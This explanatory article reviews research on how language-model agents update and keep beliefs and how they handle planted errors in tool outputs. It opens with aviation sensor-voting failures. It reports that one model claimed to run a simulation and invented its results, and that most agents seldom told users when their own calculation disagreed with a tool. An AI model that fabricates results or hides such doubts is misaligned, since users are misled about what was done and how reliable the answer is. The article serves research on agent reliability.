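The Airbus A320 family has three vanes, and its flight-control computers reject one that differs too much from the other two. In November 2008, an A320 on a test flight crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water a few days earlier without protecting the vanes. Water got into two of them and froze in flight, blocking both at almost the same angle. The computers accepted the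 matching pair and rejected the third vane, the only one still measuring correctly.

The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test the system that prevents a stall. The system never intervened, because the two blocked vanes still showed a safe angle. The stall warning did sound, and the third vane must have triggered it, since the blocked vanes couldn't have. The vote had therefore removed the correct reading from the protection system but not from the alarm. The crew tried to recover but lost control, and the BEA also blamed the decision to test at such a low altitude.

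Six years later, two vanes on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles as it climbed from Bilbao. The flight-control computers again relied on the blocked pair, but this time the protection system intervened when it shouldn't have. Its activation angle falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 flew faster, the activation angle dropped below the angle of the stuck vanes, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. Europe's aviation regulator then told A320-family crews in this situation to switch off two of the three air-data units, which disables the protection.

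In both cases, the vote compared three readings of the same quantity at the same moment, while other information pointed to the fault. As an aircraft slows in level flight, its angle of attack has to increase to maintain lift, so two vanes that stay still while the airspeed falls are probably stuck, even if they agree closely.

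## Whether language-model agents hold and use consistent beliefs

To follow the earlier sections' advice on what to believe, a language-model agent must be able to update its beliefs, keep them, and act on them. It can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, after the status tool returns "down", the agent should work out that the probability of an outage is 1/3. Forty tool calls later, it should still have that estimate, adjusted for the time that has passed. And it should not tell customers that the site is down when it considers this less likely than not.

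### Updating on stated evidence

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how closely language models follow Bayes' rule. They first checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other, for example whether it gave the same probability for two wordings of the same question. When they asked each question in a separate chat, nearly every model broke each of the rules they tested in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked related questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. An agent that will need a probability again should write it down, because a new session may produce a different one.

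The main experiment used two guessing games. In 20 Questions, the model identifies an animal from yes-or-no answers. The correct likelihoods for this game are unknown, so the researchers calculated the reference posterior from the model's own judgement of how well each animal fits each answer. This shows whether a model's beliefs follow from its own judgements, but not whether those judgements are right. In ProteinWorld, the model identifies an invented protein from the results of experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of each protein's properties and how each experiment's result depends on those properties, so there is only one correct posterior.

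When five open models answered without reasoning first, all of them moved far from the correct posterior within a few experiments. By the end of both games, they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player did.

In one small ProteinWorld case, four proteins are equally likely before a measurement returns −1.47. Two of them almost never produce such a value, and Xylocorein is 29 times as likely to produce it as the remaining protein, so the probability of Xylocorein is 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643, as if the likelihood ratio were only 1.8. With reasoning, it calculated each likelihood and got 0.967. This was typical of the reasoning models on this version of the game. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut off before the calculation was complete, though they also spent thousands of tokens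 rechecking correct results. In 20 Questions, reasoning helped less, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods, so the model has to approximate them. The table shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in one case:

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
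|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

With reasoning only, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided that it needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it described doing so and invented the results. When told not to simulate, it made rough approximations and gave zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being correct, so no later experiment could have raised their probability. When it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind current models, and even Gemma 4 31B recognised that it had no simulator. But code is still safer for any update that an agent can't work out by reasoning alone.

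Training can also improve updating, depending on what the model learns from. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns after each round which one the traveller preferred. They compared a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations with one trained on the flights that travellers actually preferred. The first made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with 33% for guessing.

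Training on the correct answers worked less well. In the early rounds, the assistant knows little about the traveller, so the most reasonable recommendation is often wrong, and training on the correct answer penalises it. The score somewhat favours the first model because it measures agreement with the Bayesian assistant, which was that model's teacher. But the first model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the option the Bayesian assistant ranked last an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the second model.

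### How much evidence stands behind a belief

Two agents can hold the same probability and rightly update it by different amounts after the same observation. Suppose one has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both began by treating all rates of heads as equally likely, both give heads a probability of 0.5. After one more head, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

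Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction a belief's content, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure weight, they gave models some evidence about a coin, added 16 new tosses, and estimated how strongly the final answer depended on the old share of heads (*a*) and on the new share (*S*). The weight is then:

$$w = 16 \times \frac{a}{S}$$

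For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so the weight is 64.

Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the prompt listed every outcome, and the weight of 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Even when a model reached the same estimate from the list and the totals, the same 16 new tosses usually moved the two estimates by different amounts. In four of the six models tested this way, the estimate based on totals moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on totals, so no single correction would work for every model.

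Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep no running count of their evidence but judge its weight each time from the text in their context. Their results with reasoning support this. Three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. Their answers then gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed in full or given as totals. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list.

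An agent that shortens its notes can lose track of how much evidence supports an estimate. "The tool catches about 95% of outages" leaves out whether the figure comes from 20 outages or 2,000. "The tool caught 19 of 20 outages" keeps that information, but the agent also has to calculate with the counts when new outcomes arrive.

### Keeping a belief over a long task

Most agents carry their beliefs forward only as a growing transcript. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, replaced the transcript with an explicit, written belief state. They used two copies of a small language model, one to maintain the belief and one to choose actions. Each step works as follows:

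1. The belief model reads the goal, the previous belief and the newest observation.
2. It writes an updated belief as a list of short claims, such as where the agent is or what it is carrying. Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown.
3. The action model reads the goal, this list and the newest observation, and chooses an action. It doesn't see the earlier history.
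4. The environment returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers trained both models together. They rewarded the action model for completing the task. They rewarded the belief model for claims that followed from the last belief and the new observation, matched the true state of the game, and used a range of labels, as well as for the agent's eventual success. Training used one kind of text adventure game, with up to 15 turns. These are the success rates on three kinds of game with up to 100 turns:

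| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| Trained to choose actions directly | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| MEM1, which keeps a condensed memory | 37.3% | 45.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |

The action model read a nearly constant amount of text no matter how long the game lasted. But the Qwen3-4B version succeeded less often on cooking games (69.0%) than the same model trained to choose actions directly (75.5%).

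The share of claims that the agent marked "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52% over a game, and the Brier score of its beliefs improved from 0.40 to 0.28. If this is the usual version of the score for yes-or-no claims, giving every claim a probability of 50% would score 0.25, slightly better than the agent's final score. A list of separately labelled claims also can't easily represent how facts depend on each other. If two servers share a power supply, labelling both "server A is down" and "server B is down" as "possible" omits the fact that they tend to fail together.

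In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) applied a similar idea to predicting real events. His system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, stores its belief as a short structured record with a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and a list of open questions. At each step, the model reads everything so far, then writes a revised record and chooses a search or another tool. A program runs the tool and adds the record, the action and the result to the history. The model has at most ten steps and can submit a forecast at any time. The system averages the forecasts from five separate runs.

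Despite the name, the model writes down a new probability without calculating any likelihoods. Murphy calls the update "'Bayesian-inspired' rather than exact Bayesian inference". In one run, the agent had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 after a first search suggested that renaming attempts usually fail. It then rose to 0.65 after finding an executive order and learning that Google Maps had changed its label. That jump implies a likelihood ratio of about 35, which is high for evidence about a different site. The probability stayed at 0.65 through several inconclusive searches, then dropped to 0.28 at the last step, when the agent concluded that WorldAtlas used static images that took years to update. It had seen signs of this earlier, so it changed its mind by thinking about old evidence,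 as in Demski's argument. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time. The other four runs missed the point about static images, and the average forecast was 0.57.

Murphy compared the system with a version that kept the full history but no belief record, using 400 forecasting questions. His score runs from 0 to 100, and always answering 50% would earn 50. Adding the record raised the score from 70.2 to 73.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 points with Gemini 3 Flash. The score fell by 0.4 points with GPT-5.4, a difference that may be due to chance. The record is useful for some models, but the experiment doesn't establish whether it improves the final judgement or leads the agent to better searches.

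In a smaller test on 100 questions, the agent saw only its latest record, action and result at each step, without the earlier history. On the 92 questions that both versions completed, it scored 75.1, compared with 72.7 with the full history. The difference isn't statistically significant, but nothing suggests that discarding the history hurt performance. In theory, a correct belief state makes the history unnecessary, although similar scores don't prove that these records were complete.

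### Acting on a belief

An agent can give an answer even when, by its own account, other answers are still possible. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The agents in the study had to gather evidence to find a hidden answer, for example by lifting cups to find a red cylinder. Before each action, the agent listed the answers it still considered possible. It was prompted to answer only once the evidence identified a single one.

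The experiment used three small vision-language models and three sets of tasks: seven existing games (HiddenGames), 15 new puzzles in which the agent sees a large scene through a small window (Pro-Worlds), and ten searches in simulated kitchens (RoboQuest). The researchers looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent had listed several possible answers. The agents answered anyway on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and tasks.

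To correct this, the researchers used the fact that the simulator knows exactly which answers the evidence still allows. During training, they scored each action by how well it suited that posterior. If the cylinder could be under cup 2 or cup 4, lifting either cup scored 0, and naming cup 4 scored −7.42, even if the cylinder was there. After training, the agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where they shouldn't have. They also finished far more episodes with enough evidence for their answer:

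| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
| After training | 51% | 12% | 74% |

Accuracy rose by 17.1 percentage points on average. Training that rewarded only a correct final answer lowered average accuracy by 1.0 or 5.1 points, depending on the algorithm. As with the flight recommendations, rewarding the outcome also rewards lucky guesses. Sin and colleagues raise the same objection to how Agent-BRACE rewards beliefs. If two cups are equally likely, a reward based on the true state favours an agent that names only the right cup over one that correctly lists both.

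The agents' improvement did not come from better beliefs. On Pro-Worlds, the share of turns on which the list was exactly right fell for all three models, including from 82% to 75% for Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers also rewarded one model's lists but not its actions. On HiddenGames, that model's accuracy was about the same as without training, and on RoboQuest it fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. Teaching an agent to state what it knows is evidently not enough to make it act on that knowledge.

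Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same problem inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the entire grid at every step, so nothing was hidden. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the agent's position and the state of the key and door from the model's internal activations, and treated the resulting probabilities *q*(*s*) as its belief. They also inferred from its choices how much it seemed to value each state. If *g*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the state that action *a* leads to from *s*, the belief–action gap is:

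$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a') \;-\; \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a)$$

This is the value that the agent gives up by choosing *a* instead of the best action under its own belief.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act immediately to 0.268 when it could reason first. But its decoded belief became less precise. On states that the probes had not been trained on, they identified the exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the actions fit the belief better without making the belief sharper. The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

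Their other evidence doesn't depend on these estimates. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though the model correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked which action the model favoured as it reasoned, and asked it six questions about the current state along the way. Its favoured action changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers becoming correct or incorrect. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good action to a worse one, all six answers remained correct.

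### Whether a reported belief drives behaviour

An operator who reads "probability of an outage: 0.33" in an agent's notes can't be sure the agent will act on that number. The studies above show that the same model can give inconsistent probabilities in separate chats, and that its beliefs can differ depending on how someone measures them. For example, after a list of 64 coin tosses, Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next outcome closely followed the share of heads, but its stated estimate of that share barely changed.

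A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses, so reading the belief from the activations doesn't settle the question either. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the flight model trained on true answers held more information about the traveller's preferences than its recommendations reflected. In the grid experiment, adding a direction associated with an action to the activations produced that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, since a different edit might have worked.

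Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if the action it would otherwise have taken had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was at least 0.95. The added sentence recommended an action rather than stating a belief about the state, but the result suggests a belief is more likely to affect behaviour if it is in the text the model reads before acting.

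An agent's design can strengthen the connection between its stated beliefs and its actions. In Agent-BRACE, the action model receives information about earlier events only through a written list of beliefs, so anything missing from the list can't influence its choice. It could still ignore the labels and treat "possible" like "confirmed". In the standard version of Murphy's forecaster, the model also receives the full history, so it can bypass its own record. A direct test for any agent is to change one entry, for example from "probable" to "unlikely", and see whether its actions change as they should.

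Without such a test, an operator can treat the agent's stated belief as one more report about a hidden state, with its own error rates. Sin's trained agents rarely answered against their own lists, so the lists predict fairly well whether an agent will continue searching. This doesn't prove that the list causes the decision, because both could result from the same reading of the evidence.

### When nobody states the error rates

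Most of these tests don't require the agent to work out how reliable its evidence is. ProteinWorld's prompt includes every likelihood. In the cup task, lifting a cup always reveals what is under it, and in the grid task, the whole grid is visible. In the standard flight task, travellers always choose the option that best fits their preferences. A real status tool doesn't come with its false-alarm rate. If an agent assumes a rate of 1% when the true rate is 10%, it can apply Bayes' rule correctly to a "down" report and still put the probability that the service is down at 0.83 instead of 0.33.

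Even telling a model a source's error rate may not help much. Li and colleagues gave six models a source's estimate of the probability that a coin would land heads, and told them that the source's earlier reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. Only Qwen3-32B behaved as a sensible observer would, discounting the less accurate source from the start and abandoning either source once the tosses clearly contradicted it.

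Murphy's forecaster had to judge real search results without being given likelihoods. Murphy tried replacing its direct updates with explicit Bayesian updates on the same evidence. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't. Murphy used the logarithm of the ratio between the two ratings as the log likelihood ratio and multiplied it by a factor *α* to allow for overlapping evidence. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the direct updates and 63.1 for no update.

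The explicit method lost even though Murphy chose *α* to suit these same questions. The ratings were poor estimates of the likelihoods, and this probably explains the loss better than any fault in Bayes' rule. When the ratings used only the raw text of each result, the best *α* was 0.05, which amounts to ignoring nearly all of the evidence. Papamarkou and colleagues' coding controller avoided this problem by using measured error rates, but measuring them requires past cases with known answers.

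## What language-model agents do with wrong tool outputs

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, groups tool results with documents and search results as "conversational inputs". Anthropic asks Claude to judge these inputs by their source. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of unreliable websites. If one copy of Claude delegates work to another, the second copy's report is also a conversational input. Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information, not commands.

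OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. Its first draft, from 2024, ranked tools below the platform, the developer and the user. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from that draft that models should assume tool outputs contain untrusted data and should treat instructions in them as information. The rule mainly covers whether a model should follow instructions in a tool output, and offers little guidance on judging whether the output is correct.

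Anthropic's advice comes closer to addressing what the model should believe, since it gives the model a rough prior for how reliable each kind of source is. But the model still has to decide what counts as clear evidence of a fault, and whether a conflict with its own answer qualifies.

Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving models false information. ClashEval (2024), an early benchmark by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, measured how often models relied on wrong information in the prompt when they could answer correctly without it. It also measured how this depended on the size of the error and the model's confidence. In later studies, the agent called the tools itself.

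### Errors planted in three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools, each tool on a different kind of task. They took correct tool outputs and changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

For web search, the researchers used 418 factual questions. The agent wrote its own queries, and a search engine returned up to five results for each. A separate model then rewrote the results to support a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen in advance. For a question about who the German chancellor is, the wrong answer might be a former chancellor (Olaf Scholz), an invented person (Teslan Fengrave), or the right answer to a different question ("11").

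In the second task, the agent had to summarise documents that it knew only by title, and could ask a sub-agent (a second language model) for a summary of each. The researchers either replaced one of the summary's main claims with a false one or added a false claim. For example, one altered summary described the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, as using convolution instead of attention.

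The third task was arithmetic with a code executor. The agent's program ran normally, but the researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, or between about 2 and 101 for large errors. They also reversed the sign in half the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent repeated the planted error in its final answer. The override rate is the same share among items that the agent could answer correctly without the tool, meaning that it was right in at least two of three attempts. The averages over the 14 models were:

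| Tool and planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search, invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search, answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent, main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code, error of up to a factor of 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code, error of a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

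Models differed greatly in how often they adopted wrong tool outputs. With plausible errors in search results, the rate ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83% for GPT-5.4 nano. With the smaller errors in code, it ranged from 5% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60% for GPT-5.4 nano, even though that model solved 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool. Reasoning before answering helped both of the Qwen models that the researchers tested with and without it. In the larger model, it cut adoption of the smaller code errors from 38% to 19%.

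Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive, so the researchers also tried four stronger ones on 90 of the search questions, using only plausible errors:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the main group but similar to those of its best models. They are also imprecise, because each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without it. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

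Errors reduced accuracy more when a task required two tools. In one test, six models had to look up a fact, find the matching value in a table and use it in a calculation. With correct tool outputs, they got over 98% of these tasks right. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 26% if the fact came from a sub-agent and to 20% if it came from web search.

Agents may be more likely to accept planted errors than the errors tools make in normal use. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images, and recorded the answer an agent would have given before and after each call. In the 309 cases where the earlier answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer 43 times (13.9%). This is well below the override rates for plausible planted errors, though the tasks are different and another model labeled which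 outputs were wrong.

### Whether this is overreliance

The word "overreliance" implies that agents trust tools more than they should. A high override rate alone can't show this, because a perfectly rational agent could also have one.

Suppose an agent is right 85% of the time without a tool, which is close to the models' average on the arithmetic problems. Its tool is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 questions, we would expect:

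| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right without the tool | 8,415 | 85 |
| Agent wrong without the tool | 1,485 | 15 |

If the agent and the tool give different answers whenever they are both wrong, they disagree on 1,585 questions. The tool is right on 1,485 of these, or about 94%, so an agent that knows nothing else about a question should side with the tool. Always doing so makes it right on 99% of all questions. But its override rate will be 100%, because that rate is calculated only from the 85 questions where deferring was a mistake and leaves out the 1,485 where deferring corrected the agent.

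More generally, let *p* be the agent's probability of being right on a particular question and *q* the tool's. If they disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of the tool are:

$$\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

When the two answers differ, the agent should keep its own only if its odds of being right are better than the tool's. Those odds depend on the question as well as on the agent's average accuracy. For a sum that the agent gets right 99.9% of the time, its odds are 999 to 1 and the tool's are 99 to 1, so its answer is about ten times as likely to be correct as the tool's. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that harm from tools is concentrated in these cases, where the model's support for its own answer already exceeds what the tool can be expected to provide. The same willingness to revise an answer helps when the model's belief in it is weak.

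Agents in Yang's study seemed to take their own ability into account to some extent. They adopted 13% of the smaller errors in additions and 57% of those in logarithms, which are much harder to check by hand. But GPT-5.4 nano adopted 53% of the errors in additions, so this was not true of every model.

Some of the highest override rates come from tasks where deferring to the tool was clearly sensible. In one, agents answered four-option multiple-choice questions about a long text they hadn't seen, and could ask a sub-agent for a report on it. The override rate was 91.9%. But the agents were right only 40% of the time without the report, compared with 25% for random guessing and 99% with a correct report. Many of the correct answers that the false reports displaced must have been lucky guesses. Similarly, when a document was too recent for any model to have read, an agent could only guess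 its main claim from the title.

Agents that accepted plausible search errors were also not clearly irrational. The researchers changed every search result relevant to the answer, so several pages could agree on the same false value. Even an agent that is 99% sure of its own answer should give it up unless it thinks the chance that all those pages share an error is more than about 1%. An agent might have good reason to suspect a shared error, since web pages often copy each other, but nothing in the results indicated that someone had rewritten them.

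The objection doesn't apply to outputs that can't be right. A tool's average reliability is irrelevant if it returns "11" when the question asks who the chancellor is. On average, models still adopted 12.6% of answers taken from other questions, and the override rate was 6.6%. Some of the adopted answers may have looked reasonable, such as one year in place of another. The best models made this mistake much less often. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 4.6% of these answers, and only 0.9% when it knew the right one.

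Agents can also notice some large numerical errors without redoing the calculation. In one problem, the agent needs the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is about 7.05. If the tool returns 7.4, the agent has to do the calculation itself to notice the error, but if the tool returns −7.05, it only needs to know that this logarithm must be positive. Agents still adopted 15% of the smaller errors when the sign was reversed, compared with 56% when it wasn't. GPT-5.4 nano adopted 55% of the errors larger than a factor of two, while Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 0.7%. The researchers didn't test the four stronger models with these kinds of errors, so the evidence of overreliance is strongest for the weaker models.

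An agent that suspected the code executor could also have tested it by running a program that prints a known number, such as 100. The researchers multiplied every number in the output by the same factor, so the executor might have displayed 112. This would have exposed the fault, and the agent could then have divided its original answer by 1.12. Running the original program again could not expose the fault, because the factor stayed the same for the whole problem.

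### The same number from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same wrong information without a tool call. In one version, the user supplied it, for example by pasting search results into the question. In another, it appeared under the heading "Context".

| Source of the error | Adoption, tool call | Adoption, user | Adoption, context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
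| Sub-agent's summary | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Whether search results and summaries came from a tool or the user made little difference, although the context heading made the models somewhat more likely to adopt search results. For code, the models almost never adopted the wrong number when the user supplied it, with the override rate falling from 39.4% to 0.2%. They could therefore nearly always reject a wrong result when they could calculate the right one themselves.

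One explanation is that models trust a code executor more than a user, which would be reasonable for arithmetic, but the agents' instructions may explain as much of the difference. The standard prompt told agents with the executor to "use the tool to solve the problem" and told agents without it to solve the problem themselves. An agent that follows the first instruction may never work out its own answer, and then it has nothing to compare with the output. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the versions differed in tool access and interaction structure, as well as in where the number came from.

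This affects how to interpret the override rates for code. An agent that can solve a problem without a tool may not have solved it before reading the tool's output. In many cases, the agent may have reasonably left the calculation to a program that is normally better at it, and so had no answer of its own to use instead.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

Some agents clearly did notice a problem. Nearly every model made more calls to the code executor when its outputs were wrong than when they were right. For six models, the researchers also examined the reasoning before the final answer, in runs where the agent adopted a plausible error. These are the shares in which the reasoning mentioned a conflict or the correct value:

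| Model | Search: conflict | Search: correct value | Code: conflict | Code: correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 18% | 88% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 29% | 96% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15% | 8% | 4% | 1% |

With the code executor, the two Qwen models usually wrote down the right answer in their reasoning and then gave the wrong one. The GPT models appear to notice far fewer conflicts, but this may be misleading because OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning. Few runs of the other two models, both from Google's Gemini family, had a readable summary. A "conflict" could also be a remark about rounding or formatting, and a model could mention the correct value without believing it. Even so, an agent that calculates the right number and reads a different one from the tool seems to have reason to doubt at least one of them.

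This resembles the gap between belief and action described in the previous section, but it could also be a mistake about which source to trust. An agent that assumes Python is always right will treat a mismatch as evidence that its own arithmetic is wrong. That conclusion is usually correct for a normal interpreter, but it is unreasonable when the agent has carefully worked out the answer several times or when the output has an impossible sign.

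Agents rarely told the user that a tool might be unreliable. They did so in only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a planted error from search or code. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which included one in just over half of its answers in the search task. The rate for the other 13 models together was 1.5%.

The agents' failure to warn users is a stronger criticism than their adoption rates, because it holds whether the agent or the tool was more likely to be right. An agent that follows a tool because it thinks the tool is 94% likely to be right can still tell the user that its own calculation gave a different result, and the user may be able to settle the question in seconds. The criticism applies only to agents that noticed a conflict, since the others had nothing to report.

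### Attempts to reduce adoption

The simplest remedy is an extra instruction in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested three with the same six models they had used to compare tools with users. "Compare" told the agent to check the output against what it already knew. "Verify" told it to look for independent evidence, by changing the query or the calculation method, if the output conflicted with its knowledge. "Disclose" told it to report any unresolved conflict and explain its choice.

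| Instruction | Search, adoption | Search, accuracy | Sub-agent, adoption | Sub-agent, accuracy | Code, adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% |

Adoption is measured on plausible errors, and accuracy on the same tasks with correct outputs. With the code tool, accuracy stayed above 99% under every instruction. "Compare" reduced adoption the most for search and sub-agents, but it also made agents reject some correct outputs. Nearly all of the accuracy loss in search came from Qwen3-30B, which dropped from 91% to 72%. "Verify" had a smaller effect on adoption in those two tasks and didn't reduce accuracy.

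The experiment probably underestimates how useful verification would be in practice. In the search task, the researchers altered the results of every query and removed those that still contained the right answer. An agent that followed the "verify" instruction by searching again could find only more support for the error, so it had to rely on its own knowledge. Running a second program in the code executor was no more helpful, unless the agent printed a number it already knew. Even so, GPT-5.4 nano adopted 31% of code errors with the instruction, down from 60% without it.

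Reliability labels had even less effect. The researchers attached a label to each search result and told the agent to consider the label. Adoption was 70.3% with a "low" reliability label and 74.9% with a "high" one. Numerical labels of 0.10 and 0.95 led to adoption rates of 71.5% and 73.7%, a difference that could be due to chance after allowing for the number of comparisons. Naming a source such as Wikipedia, Reuters or Reddit made only a small difference. None of the labels had a clear effect unless the prompt told the agent to consider them.

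An agent that took the label of 0.10 literally should have changed its behaviour much more. These six models answered about 53% of the search questions correctly without a tool. When such an agent disagrees with a source that is right 10% of the time, its own answer is about ten times as likely to be correct as the source's. The agents may not have read the label as a probability, since nothing explained where it came from. But the weak response fits the coin-toss experiments in the previous section, where most models also failed to use a source's stated accuracy properly.

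Training had mixed results. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, and the researchers tried it once with only correct tool outputs and once with added examples of a model resisting wrong ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the one that resists the error. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model generate its own answers and rewards the correct ones. In the table, each cell gives the change in adoption of plausible search errors, followed by the change in accuracy with correct results, in percentage points:

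| Training method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, correct outputs | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Fine-tuning, with resistance | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| DPO | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| GRPO | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Only DPO reduced adoption in all three models, and for two of them the reduction may be due to chance. The training runs were small, with 194 to 258 examples for fine-tuning, 327 pairs for DPO and 452 questions for GRPO, so they are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with far more data. The fine-tuning examples came from Qwen3-30B, which may be why fine-tuning harmed the other two models more. A fifth method trained a smaller Gemma model on a teacher model's signals. It did not reduce adoption, and it cut the model's accuracy when tool results were correct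 from 93% to between 59% and 73%.

Like the outcome-based training in the previous section, GRPO rewards lucky guesses. Half of the training cases here contained wrong outputs, so a model that learns from them may come to treat tools as much less reliable than they normally are. A reward for resisting errors has to reflect how often the tools will be wrong in use.

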